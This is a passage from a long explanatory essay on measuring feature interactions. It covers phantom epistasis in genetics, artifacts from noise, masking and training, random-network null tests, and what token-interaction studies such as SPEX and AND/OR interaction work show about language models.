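| First marker absent | 0% | 10% |
| First marker present | 10% | 60% |

Each carrier gains exactly 1 unit, so the average trait in the four groups is 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and the interaction contrast is 0.4. There is only one cause, so nothing in the biology interacts. The product of the two markers is simply better evidence of the hidden variant than the markers are when added up. In general,

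contrast = b × (c₁₁ − c₁₀ − c₀₁ + c₀₀)

where b is the effect of the hidden variant and each c is the share of carriers in one group.

De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, work out when this happens, using a regression version of the same model. The contrast is zero if the hidden variant is independent of both markers, because all four shares are then equal. It is also zero if one marker is independent of the other two variants, because the shares then depend only on the other marker. Finally, it is zero if the hidden variant is an exact sum of the markers, because the additive terms then capture its whole effect. Phantom epistasis therefore arises only when all three variants are jointly but imperfectly correlated, which a researcher who has measured only the markers can't check.

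A simulation using real genotypes from UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested how often a hidden causal variant produces a false interaction. The causal variant was a position on chromosome 1 that had a purely additive effect on the simulated trait and explained 1% of its variance. This variant was then hidden, and a marker right next to it was tested for an interaction with another marker further away. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time, but with 250,000 people and a squared correlation of about 0.1 between the markers, the rate reached 28%.

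Some geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by testing only pairs of markers with a squared correlation below 0.1, but that threshold is close to where the false positive rate peaks. In these simulations, the rate fell back to about 5% when the squared correlation was below 0.01 or above 0.9, or when the markers were on different chromosomes.

Larger samples make the problem worse because the phantom contrast exists in the population, so more data shrink the standard error without changing the contrast. If the contrast is half a standard error with 10,000 people, a test at the 5% level detects it about 8% of the time. With 250,000 people, the contrast is 2.5 standard errors, and the test detects it about 71% of the time.

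Even uncorrelated markers can, in principle, show an interaction produced by a hidden variant. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) draws attention to associations among three variants that don't show up in any pair. In the extreme case, each variant has a frequency of one-half, and the hidden one occurs in exactly those individuals that have both markers or neither. Any two of the three are then independent, yet the interaction contrast between the markers is 2b, where b is the effect of the hidden variant. Such three-way associations seem to be common in at least one line of Iberian pigs.

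### A replicated finding that did not hold up

In 2014, a team led by Gibran Hemani studied 846 people and 7,339 genes and reported 30 pairs of markers that interacted to affect gene activity in human blood. The interactions replicated in two other datasets.

Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, tested the interactions in 450 people whose whole genomes had been sequenced. Many replicated strongly, but in each of these cases a single third variant in the sequence data could explain all of the apparent interaction. Replication did little to rule out this explanation, because a new sample from a similar population has much the same correlations among its variants.

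Hemani's team replied that this couldn't account for interactions between a marker near the gene and one far away from it, but further analysis changed their minds. In their *Retraction Note* (2021), they report that their test gives too many false positives when a variant near the gene has a large additive effect and the markers capture it imperfectly. For a distant marker that is independent of everything near the gene, the true contrast is zero, so the false positives must come from an error in the test's estimate of how much chance variation to expect. All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, and all except Greg Gibson agreed to retract the paper.

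There is decent evidence that some such interactions are real. *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping* adjusted each of 131 replicated interactions for nearby sequenced variants that affect the same gene, and 57 remained significant. However, the study adjusted for only one variant at a time and had less accurate data on rare variants.

Sequencing everyone in a study is often impractical. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, propose a check that instead uses family trees reconstructed from public genomes. If a mutation happened only once, its carriers are the descendants on one branch of the local family tree. A hidden variant can imitate an interaction only if its carriers closely match one of the four groups in the table above, after allowing for the separate effects of the markers.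 The method searches the branches near both markers for matches and calculates how large an effect a variant on each matching branch would need. If every match would need an implausibly large effect, the interaction is more credible.

In simulations, this method separated true from phantom interactions well even when the markers were only 500,000 DNA letters apart, except when the variants were rare. Ignatieva and Ferreira also applied it to 12 of the retracted interactions. For each, a hidden variant with an effect of 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could have been enough to produce the apparent interaction. They conclude that the data can't distinguish an additive explanation from an interaction, which doesn't prove that the interactions are false.

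### Trained models also learn stand-ins

Phantom epistasis can improve prediction even though it misleads researchers studying causes. Misztal and colleagues cite simulations in which, when markers were sparse, models with interactions predicted a purely additive trait better than additive models did. Better prediction on new data therefore does not prove that an interaction is causal, and training a model to predict favors learning phantom interactions.

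A spam filter might check only whether a message contains "free" and "offer", with no access to the sender, which is what makes the message spam. If spammers send 0% of messages with neither word, 10% of those with either word alone and 60% of those with both, the most accurate filter outputs exactly those probabilities. An exact interaction index then gives the two words a score of 0.4. The score correctly shows that the filter responds to the words jointly, which matters to anyone trying to evade it, but it doesn't mean that the words combine to make a message spam.

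Correlated features cause a different problem, even when nothing is missing. Suppose two features are always both present or both absent in the training data, and the correct output is 2 when they are present and 0 when they are not. These three functions all fit perfectly:

x₁ + x₂, 2x₁, 2x₁x₂

The interaction contrast is 0 for the first two functions and 2 for the third. The functions differ only on inputs with one feature and not the other, which never occur in the data, so the learning algorithm determines the interaction. Good performance on test data from the same source doesn't distinguish them either. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, trained a neural network on two closely correlated features and got an R² of 0.92 on test data. When they varied one feature and held the other fixed, many of the resulting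 inputs lay in regions with no training examples.

A learning algorithm can introduce interactions even when the features are independent and the true function is a plain sum. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested this by running the same explanation methods on the true function and on models trained on noisy samples from it. On an additive function, the methods correctly found no interactions. On a random forest trained on 3,000 examples of that function, the largest false interaction was 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations of the model's output, depending on the method. For a small neural network, it was 0.01 to 0.02.

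False interactions are unsurprising in a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each split the data at thresholds. A tree may split on one feature and then on a second at a different threshold in each branch, so that the effect of the second depends on the first. One of Oh's methods computes interactions in trees exactly and still found a false interaction of 0.047, so the interactions, though small, are in the forest itself and are not due to sampling error in the explanation.

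Training can also remove a relationship that exists in the data. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, XGBoost, another model that combines many trees, relied mostly on one of the two. Oh's method labelled the copy inactive in 72% of cases. This label correctly described what the model used, but it would have misled a researcher looking for redundancy in the data.

### Noise grows with the order of the interaction

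A contrast among k factors adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², the variances add up whatever the signs, so

variance of a k-way contrast = 2^k σ²

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Averaging over backgrounds reduces the standard error, but less so as the interaction order rises. The last column of this table gives the standard error of a Banzhaf score for a ten-token prompt when a researcher measures each of the 1,024 outputs once.

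| Factors in the interaction | Outputs in one contrast | Standard error of one contrast | Standard error of the Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2σ | 0.125σ |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8σ | 0.25σ |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7σ | σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32σ | 32σ |

With ten tokens, the interaction score for a pair averages 256 separate contrasts, which cancels most of the noise, while the score for all ten tokens uses only one. Noise can therefore make estimated high-order terms large when the true ones are zero, as it did in the simulated protein of Park and colleagues.

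Harsanyi dividends are especially fragile because many of them depend on the same outputs. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and the output with only the first token present is wrong by 0.1. That error enters the dividend of every set that contains the first token, so it shifts 524,288 dividends by 0.1 each, up or down depending on whether the set has an odd or even number of tokens.

A language model usually gives the same output for the same input, but measurements of its interactions become noisy when a researcher fills gaps with randomly chosen replacements, samples the model's answers, or estimates an index from a fraction of the possible masks. In Oh's experiments, the random variation in a feature's interaction effect was 25% of the feature's total importance with ten replacement rows, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500.

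Noise in the estimate depends on the design of the comparison as well as the number of samples. Oh uses the same replacement row in all four cells of a contrast, so purely additive effects cancel exactly in every sample. Drawing a new replacement for each cell would leave noise even for an additive model.

There are also many scores to test. Twenty tokens form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If none of them interact, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about 10 pairs and 57 triples on average.

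### Reactions to broken text

Taking more samples doesn't help if the masked prompts are unrealistic. Ferrando and colleagues' warning about such inputs applies to almost every token interaction score, because a prompt with half its words masked may be unlike anything in the training data.

A simple model shows how this can create an interaction. Suppose two words add 1 and 2 to a logit, and the model also lowers the logit by 0.5 whenever any part of the prompt is missing, however much is missing. The intact prompt gives 3. Keeping only the first word gives 0.5, keeping only the second gives 1.5, and removing both gives −0.5. The contrast is

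3 − 0.5 − 1.5 + (−0.5) = 0.5

which is exactly the penalty for broken text. Every pair of words in the prompt would get the same false interaction if a researcher removed words from an otherwise intact prompt. If some other word is already missing, all four outputs include the penalty and it cancels.

The false score therefore depends on the index. In a 20-token prompt, the Shapley interaction index gives the intact background a weight of 1/19, so each pair gets a false score of 0.026. The Banzhaf index gives that background a weight of 1 in 262,144, so the false score is practically zero. This isn't a good reason to prefer Banzhaf in general, because most of its contrasts come from prompts with about half the tokens missing, and a real model is unlikely to respond to such text with a fixed penalty. Only a penalty that grows by a fixed amount for each missing token would leave no interaction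 at all.

The choice of replacement method made a large difference in the patching experiments on GPT-2 XL described earlier. Oh compared two methods of replacing features on six datasets, one drawing replacements from the whole training set and the other from similar examples. The correlation between the two feature rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. The share of the explanation due to interactions changed by at most 0.07. These results suggest caution about masking text, but they do not show how large the effect would be there, because they come from tables of data on subjects such as housing and insurance, and the rankings are of single features.

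More realistic replacements aren't necessarily better. When Oh simulated correlated features with a known interaction, the method detected it less reliably if replacement values were drawn from similar examples. A researcher can check whether a token interaction depends on the use of blanks by recomputing it with several kinds of replacement, but agreement among them is reassuring only if they disrupt the text in different ways.

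### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same problem. They collect cases in which common methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They also argue that correcting for multiple tests would not be enough, because many different explanations often fit the same observations equally well. The three functions of two matching features above are a small example of this.

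Their proposed safeguard is to state a null hypothesis and test against it. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to several copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues tried this control on *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomly initialized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

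A researcher could use the same test for interaction scores. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is barely low enough for testing one score. Testing all 190 pairs in a 20-token prompt, with the usual correction for multiple tests, would take at least 3,799 random networks. Recording only the largest score from each network would take far fewer, because it requires only one comparison.

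#### What a random network can rule out

Replacing a trained network's weights with random ones preserves the architecture, tokenizer, output scale and masking procedure. If random networks show the same pattern of interactions as the trained one, training isn't needed to explain the pattern. This comparison would be a useful check on the finding that tokens interact more when they are close in a sentence's grammatical structure. Words that are close in grammatical structure are often close in the text too, and an untrained network might already treat nearby positions differently from distant ones.

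The analogy with the salmon is imperfect. Any emotional response detected in a dead salmon must be false, but tokens may really interact in a random network, because it is still a nonlinear function of its inputs. If a trained model's interaction score doesn't beat those of random networks, the score is no evidence that the model learned anything, though the interaction may still be real.

A trained network can also exceed these baselines simply because training makes its outputs vary much more, which may enlarge every contrast, including those that a curved output scale creates. A fairer comparison would use a relative measure, such as the share of variance due to interactions, or test for a specific pattern.

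The control also misses artifacts that depend on learning. A random network hasn't been trained on the data, so it can't have learned the spam filter's phantom interaction. It hasn't learned the patterns of normal text either, so it won't share a trained model's learned response to blanks. In both cases the trained network would differ from the random ones, and the test would count the artifact as a discovery. Méloux and colleagues themselves call fixing dead-salmon artifacts "a very low bar".

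#### Nulls that keep the data

Herbinger and colleagues build a null distribution by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the examples, retraining the model and measuring its interactions. Shuffling preserves the correlations between features but breaks their connection to the outcome, so any interactions the retrained models show come from noise and from how the algorithm handles correlated features. A feature counts as interacting only if its score on the real data exceeds most of its scores on the shuffled data. The procedure can fail when features are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect.

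Shuffling removes additive effects along with interactions, so it doesn't simulate data in which features have only additive effects. A better simulation would fit an additive model, generate new outcomes from it with realistic noise, and retrain on those. Oh's experiment with an additive function is a version of this, and it revealed the false interactions in the random forest. Each repetition would require another training run for a large language model, so this method is practical mainly for small models.

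Neither null reveals a hidden cause. In the spam example, shuffling the labels would break the link between spam and the sender, and an additive model of the two words would leave out their product. With enough data, the filter's score of 0.4 would therefore exceed both nulls. To find out that the words don't cause spam together, someone would have to measure the sender, as Wood and colleagues did with the genome.

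## What token interactions have shown about language models

Most studies of language models score interactions between words in the prompt, since this requires only the model's outputs. Some look for grammar or idioms in the scores. Others try to explain individual answers, and one research group argues that networks use a small set of symbolic patterns.

### Idioms, grammar and speech sounds

In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025), Singhvi, Misra and colleagues looked for linguistic structure in the interaction scores of GPT-2 and BERT. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study described in the opening section, with one of the main findings reversed.

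They used the pairwise Shapley–Taylor index on English sentences, each cut to 20 tokens. Their recorded output is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. They describe the entries as logits, but they apply softmax first, so the entries are probabilities. For each pair of tokens, they estimate the contrast separately for every entry and then combine the entries into one score:

score = ‖contrast‖ / ‖output for the intact sentence‖

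where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A length is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether two tokens reinforce each other or overlap, and random error in the estimates tends to raise it. The score also depends on how sure the model is. The output vector has length 1 when the model gives a single token all the probability, and 0.1 when it spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens. The same contrast therefore counts for ten times as much in the second case.

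The clearest result is that, in both models, tokens from the same multiword expression had higher scores than other pairs at the same distances, and strong expressions had higher scores than weak ones. In a strong expression such as "close call", the words take on a meaning they don't have apart. In a weak one such as "near miss", the words often occur together but keep their ordinary meanings. A tagging program marked and classified the expressions.

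This result compares pairs with each other, so any effect of the softmax curve that is the same for all pairs cancels. Comparing strong with weak expressions also makes it less likely that familiarity alone explains the result. But the curve can still affect the comparison, because it produces larger interactions between tokens with larger separate effects. In the earlier logistic example, two cues that each add 2 to log-odds of −4 had a contrast of 0.28 in probability. If each added only 1, the contrast would be 0.04. The words of an idiom may have larger separate effects than other words. Repeating the measurement in logits, or matching pairs by the size of their separate effects, would test whether this explains the result.

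In the 2024 version of their paper, Singhvi and colleagues found that BERT's interaction scores were lower than usual for tokens in the same word, probably because the pieces of a word are easy to predict from context. A high score is therefore not a general sign that a model treats tokens as a unit.

#### A finding that reversed

To study grammar, Singhvi and colleagues counted the links between two tokens in a diagram of the sentence's grammatical dependencies. They then correlated this count with the interaction score among pairs of tokens the same distance apart in the text. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation was negative, meaning that grammatically closer tokens interacted more. In BERT, some were negative and some positive. The researchers call the correlation in GPT-2 strong, but the values run from −0.05 to −0.09, so grammatical distance accounts for less than 1%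 of the variation in the ranks of the scores.

The 2024 version reported the opposite contrast, with negative correlations in both models but stronger ones in BERT. A 2023 abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, also linked syntax to masked models such as BERT. The 2024 experiments cut sentences to 50 tokens instead of 20, which may explain the change. Because the contrast reversed between versions of the same study, it is weak evidence about how either model handles grammar. The result for idioms is better supported, since it appears in some form in all three versions.

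The claims about distance depend on the absolute size of the scores. Scores fell steadily as two tokens moved further apart, and as both moved further from the token the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that models treat distant text more like an unordered bag of words. But distant words may just matter less. If two separate effects are each halved, the interaction that a curve creates between them falls to about a quarter, even if the model combines words in the same way. The same doubt applies to the 2024 version's remark that BERT's lower scores suggest a more linear model. BERT sees the text on both sides of the missing word, so it may just be more certain of its answers.

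They also studied wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, on about 20 minutes of recordings. The sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it, and neighbouring slices of sound interacted more where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. Consonants made with a more open mouth, such as the "y" sound that begins "universe", also tended to interact more than consonants like "p" that block the air. All the slices are adjacent in time, so distance can't explain the difference, but loudness might. The reference point was silence, and vowels are louder than most consonants, so silencing a vowel changes the input more.

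### Rules planted in advance

Nobody knows which words ought to interact in GPT-2, so it is hard to tell a discovery about the model from a fault in the method. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial languages with known rules. Each network learned to tell correct strings from slightly corrupted ones, until it made no mistakes on the training or test strings. A good method should give its highest scores to the symbols the rule connects.

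In the simpler language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In the harder language, round and square brackets are nested, and every opening bracket needs a partner of the same type. Jumelet and Zuidema measured how highly each method ranked the correct partner, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0.5. This table's columns are reference points for the bracket language.

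| Method | Vector of zeros | Bracket of the other type | Other correct strings | Brackets that fit the rest of the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | not tested |

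Group ablation removes both symbols and records the change in output. Integrated Hessians add up second derivatives along a path from the reference point to the input. Archipelago keeps only the chosen symbols and compares the output with the output for a blank input.

The two Shapley indices scored perfectly when the reference point swapped bracket types, but near chance when it was a vector of zeros. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a correct string and 0 for any other. Swapping one bracket always breaks the string, but swapping both members of a matched pair, say from round to square, leaves it correct. With everything else intact, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matched pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair. A vector of zeros has no such relation to the rule, and none appeared in the network's training.

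No single combination of interaction measure and replacement method worked for both languages. On the language with matching first symbols, both Shapley indices scored perfectly when the replacements came from other strings, whether correct or corrupted. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with correct strings and 0.31 with corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with correct strings and 1.00 with corrupted ones.

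The ranking of reference points didn't carry over to English. Jumelet and Zuidema fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences are acceptable, then checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. The vector of zeros, which had been a poor choice for brackets, gave some of the best results, scoring 0.75 with the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 with Shapley–Taylor. With replacements drawn from ordinary text, the two indices scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Jumelet and Zuidema write that either success on artificial languages doesn't predict success on real ones, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than one might expect.

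They find it encouraging that many of these scores are well above 0.5. I would want a stronger baseline than 0.5, since words are often close to the word they depend on, and the results for GPT-2 and BERT show that nearby tokens interact more. A method that ranked words only by distance would probably beat 0.5 too.

The main results come from LSTMs, networks that read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Transformers gave similar results, which Jumelet and Zuidema attribute to treating the network as a black box. The experiment shows that an interaction index with the right reference point can recover the rule that a network's outputs follow. It gives little evidence about how the network applies the rule, since two very different architectures produced similar scores.

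### Finding interactions in long prompts

Jumelet and Zuidema kept their English sentences to 14 tokens because computing exact Shapley indices requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. This approach is infeasible for longer prompts, since a hundred words contain about 75 million sets of five alone.

*SPEX* finds the large interactions without checking every set. It assumes that nearly all Walsh–Fourier coefficients are close to zero and uses masks that exploit this. The first batch of masks follows a random linear pattern. The transform of the model's outputs on these masks has far fewer entries than there are coefficients, so each entry is a sum of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many entries contain just one of them.

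The method then identifies which set of words that coefficient belongs to by repeating the batch with some words flipped from present to absent or from absent to present. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes it. If flipping word 1 or word 3 changes an entry's sign, but flipping word 2 or word 4 does not, the coefficient belongs to the pair of words 1 and 3.

SPEX flips groups of words chosen with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a noisy signal. The sign changes then identify the set of words, even if noise corrupts a few of the signs. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, whereas flipping words one at a time would take one batch per word. Decoding one coefficient makes others easier to isolate, so SPEX repeats the process until its estimates stop changing.

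This still takes about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs roughly tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large coefficient together, the pairs among them should usually have large coefficients too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and removed one input from each. More than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

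This hierarchy is partly a result of the coding. The earlier function that outputs 1 only when all three inputs are present has a Walsh–Fourier coefficient of 1/8 for every set, which fits the hierarchy perfectly, but only the full set has a nonzero Harsanyi dividend. The hierarchy assumption is a sound basis for a search algorithm, but it doesn't show that a model builds large combinations out of smaller ones.

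ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains *gradient-boosted trees*, small decision trees added one after another to correct the errors of those before, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Walsh–Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest; about 200 are enough. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they are built one split at a time, so they find a combination most easily when some of its parts already improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues also tested this with planted functions. The trees beat other stand-ins by a wide margin on hierarchical functions but did worse on functions with a few interactions and no hierarchy.

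#### What the gains mean

Both methods evaluate an explanation by its *faithfulness*, the share of variance in the model's output that the explanation predicts when inputs are randomly masked. On film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned images, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression that gives each input a single score and includes no interactions.

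For the question-answering tasks, the recorded output was based on the perplexity of the original answer. As the section on scale explained, the log-perplexity used in SPEX makes cues whose effects add in log-odds look redundant, so some of the interactions in those tasks may come from the curvature of the output scale. That curvature can't explain all the interactions, because including them also improved the predictions for film reviews, where the output was a logit.

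The masks are another limitation because each one keeps about half of the inputs. For a review of 256 words, nearly every mask keeps between 104 and 152 words, so faithfulness describes how the model responds to badly damaged text. A second test is more persuasive because it starts from the intact prompt. Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose which inputs to remove, and the choices based on interactions changed the output over 20% more than those based on LASSO.

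The case studies show what interaction scores add to explanations of individual answers. In "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores words one at a time credits "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX finds the double negative. On a question about 128 sentences of background text, the largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The trolley example from the opening section is another case, with the added evidence that replacing the words changed the answer.

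SPEX also explained the description "a dog playing with a basketball", which a model gave for a photograph. Patches showing the dog and the ball had positive interactions, and patches showing different parts of the dog had negative ones. If the output here was log-perplexity, as for other generated text, the logarithm's curvature alone could make two patches of the dog look redundant. That curvature would make a positive interaction smaller, so the positive interaction between dog and ball is harder to attribute to it.

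In a case study of attention heads rather than tokens, Butler and colleagues set the outputs of chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero and recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They did this separately for three early, three middle and three late layers. The model answered new questions more accurately when the heads to remove were chosen with ProxySPEX than when they were chosen with LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up more of the explained variation in the later layers.

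This is useful for pruning a model, but the second finding needs careful interpretation. Heads in the same layer all read the same streams before any of them writes, so they can't affect each other directly. Any interaction between them has to arise afterwards, in an MLP, a later layer or the final steps that turn the stream into an answer. Marking answers right or wrong can also create an interaction, because removing either of two heads may leave the right answer narrowly ahead while removing both puts it behind.

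### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the most ambitious claim for these scores, which is that they reveal the basic patterns that a network uses for inference. The group works with two kinds of interaction. An *AND interaction* adds its effect to the output only when every word in its set is present. An *OR interaction* adds its effect when at least one of them is. The output for any masked prompt is then

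output = constant + (effects of all active AND interactions) + (effects of all active OR interactions)

Used alone, AND effects are Harsanyi dividends and can reproduce any function. OR effects keep the description short. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognize the sky, a description using only AND interactions needs a term for each of the 1,023 nonempty sets of patches, but a single OR interaction can replace them all.

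With both kinds available, there are about twice as many possible effects as outputs, so endless combinations fit equally well. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, choose the one whose effects have the smallest total size:

minimize Σ |AND effect| + Σ |OR effect|

subject to an error of at most ε on every masked prompt. A penalty of this kind usually sets many effects to zero. It also settles how much of the output goes to each kind of interaction, so the split between AND and OR is something the method learns and not something the researcher observes.

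The tolerance ε deals with noise, to which Harsanyi dividends are especially sensitive. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 2% of the average difference in output between intact and fully masked inputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier method that estimates and removes the noise, and SPEX searches with Walsh–Fourier coefficients partly to avoid the problem.

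The penalty leaves some ambiguity, even without noise. Suppose each of two words adds 1 to the output. The obvious description has two single-word effects of 1 and no interaction. But an AND interaction of 1 plus an OR interaction of 1 fits just as well, because one word alone activates only the OR and both words together activate both interactions. Each description has two terms and a total size of 2, so the penalty favors neither. All exact descriptions with only positive effects have the same total size, because every effect is active in the intact prompt and the effects must add up to the rise in output from the fully masked prompt.

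Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ten words or phrases per prompt in language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, recording log-odds. They also tested image and 3D-shape models. Of roughly 2,000 possible effects per input, an average of 10 to 79 were large, depending on the model. The 100 largest effects predicted the outputs for all the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. The number of large effects changed little with model size.

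#### The theorems on sparsity

Ren and colleagues prove that AND interactions must be sparse under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some maximum number of inputs.
- The average output rises as more inputs are present.
- The average output doesn't fall too steeply as inputs disappear. With m′ inputs present, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times its value with m inputs, for some constant p.

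Here the output is measured as the difference from the model's output on the fully masked prompt. The number of large interactions of each order then has an upper bound that grows roughly as n^p, where n is the number of inputs, whereas the number of possible sets grows exponentially. The bound also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel. If they cancel almost completely, the bound becomes too loose to be useful, and the theorem doesn't rule out such cancellation.

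In three language models with ten words per prompt, p was typically between 0.9 and 1.5, and the average output rose steadily for 85% to 90% of the prompts. The models had about 29, 51 and 30 large interactions per prompt, well below the calculated bounds of 198, 293 and 184. Prompts that broke the second condition also had fairly few large interactions, so the conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary. Ren and colleagues list functions that aren't sparse, such as one whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs is present.

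The 2026 theorem no longer requires a maximum order. It requires the average output to rise as more inputs are present, without sudden changes in the rate. It still relies on measurements to show that cancellation is limited. In language models, an average of about 38% of the total effect remained after cancellation.

#### Are these patterns inside the network?

The group gives several reasons for saying that the network encodes these patterns. A short list of interactions reproduces the output on every masked version of a prompt. Many of the same interactions recur across inputs of one category, at least in images and 3D shapes, where a list of 100 covered 83% of the large interactions for images and 69% for 3D shapes. Different models also share interactions, while individual neurons don't transfer between models in this way. Finally, the theorems suggest that interactions should be sparse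 whatever the architecture.

A network that computes a smooth function can have a short description even if none of its units corresponds to a term in that description. For example, suppose a network counts how many of ten words are present and squares the count. Written as AND interactions, its output has an effect of 1 for each word, 2 for each pair, and 0 for each larger set. Only 55 of the 1,023 possible terms are nonzero, and all 55 are large by the threshold that Ren and colleagues use, which is 5% of the largest effect. The function also meets the conditions of both theorems. But the network has one unit that squares the total, and nothing in it detects any of the 45 pairs.

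A penalty that favours few terms makes short descriptions even easier to find. A description with 100 terms that predicts 1,024 outputs is still a real compression, but of the function the network computes rather than of its internal steps. Ren and colleagues nearly concede this when they attribute sparsity to the task, which requires a network to cope smoothly with missing inputs, and say explicitly that it doesn't come from the architecture or from sparse features in the intermediate layers. Their theorem has no premise about the network's internal steps, so it can't support conclusions about them.

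Zhang and colleagues also write that AND–OR interactions aren't the only possible representation, that their method projects whatever patterns the network has onto this form, and that the whole network encodes each interaction. Read this way, their claims are supported quite well by their evidence, but the phrase "primitive inference patterns" implies much more.

#### Agreement between models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, provide the fullest evidence that different language models share interactions. They gave two models the same prompt, chose a next token that both ranked highly, and scored ten words from the prompt. An interaction counts as shared if the method extracts it from both models with the same sign.

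On average, each model had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt and 58 to 78 that appeared in that model only. The shared interactions were stronger and involved fewer words. They accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score in the more advanced models and less in older models such as BERT and Falcon-7B.

That percentage compares net effects, so cancellation strongly affects it. If a model's shared interactions add 2 to the score, and its other interactions add 5 and subtract 4, the shared ones count as two-thirds of the score even though the others have a total size of 9. Lou and colleagues treat interactions that cancel as something like noise. Some may be, but a model that combines evidence for and against an answer would produce the same pattern.

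The group also counts the effect of a single word as a first-order interaction, and Zhang and colleagues found the most sharing at the first and second orders. The models therefore agree partly about which individual words matter. This is unsurprising for models trained to predict similar text, especially when the comparison uses a token that both already favour. The extraction method may add to the agreement by resolving ties the same way for both models. Lou and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind the consistency remain an open question.

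In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), from the same group, tracked interactions during fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). They found that fine-tuning mostly removes noise-like interactions, within roughly the first 1,000 steps, and then adds new ones that resemble overfitting. Noise-like interactions are defined as those that involve many words, cancel out and seldom appear in other models, so the label is partly a matter of definition. But the new interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss widened, which is an independent sign of overfitting. The interaction scores could therefore help someone decide when to stop training, even if they don't correspond to anything in particular inside the model.

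### Two networks with identical scores

Token scores can't distinguish between networks that give the same outputs, as the opening section noted, and a small case shows how different the internal steps of such networks can be. Let a and b be two inputs, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the output be 1 if at least one is present. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. These two networks both compute the output correctly:

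Network A: ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Network B: a + ReLU(b − a)

| a | b | A's first unit | A's second unit | B's only unit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Network A counts the inputs and subtracts the excess when both are present, so it treats a and b alike. Network B passes a straight to the output and has a single unit that responds only when b is present without a.

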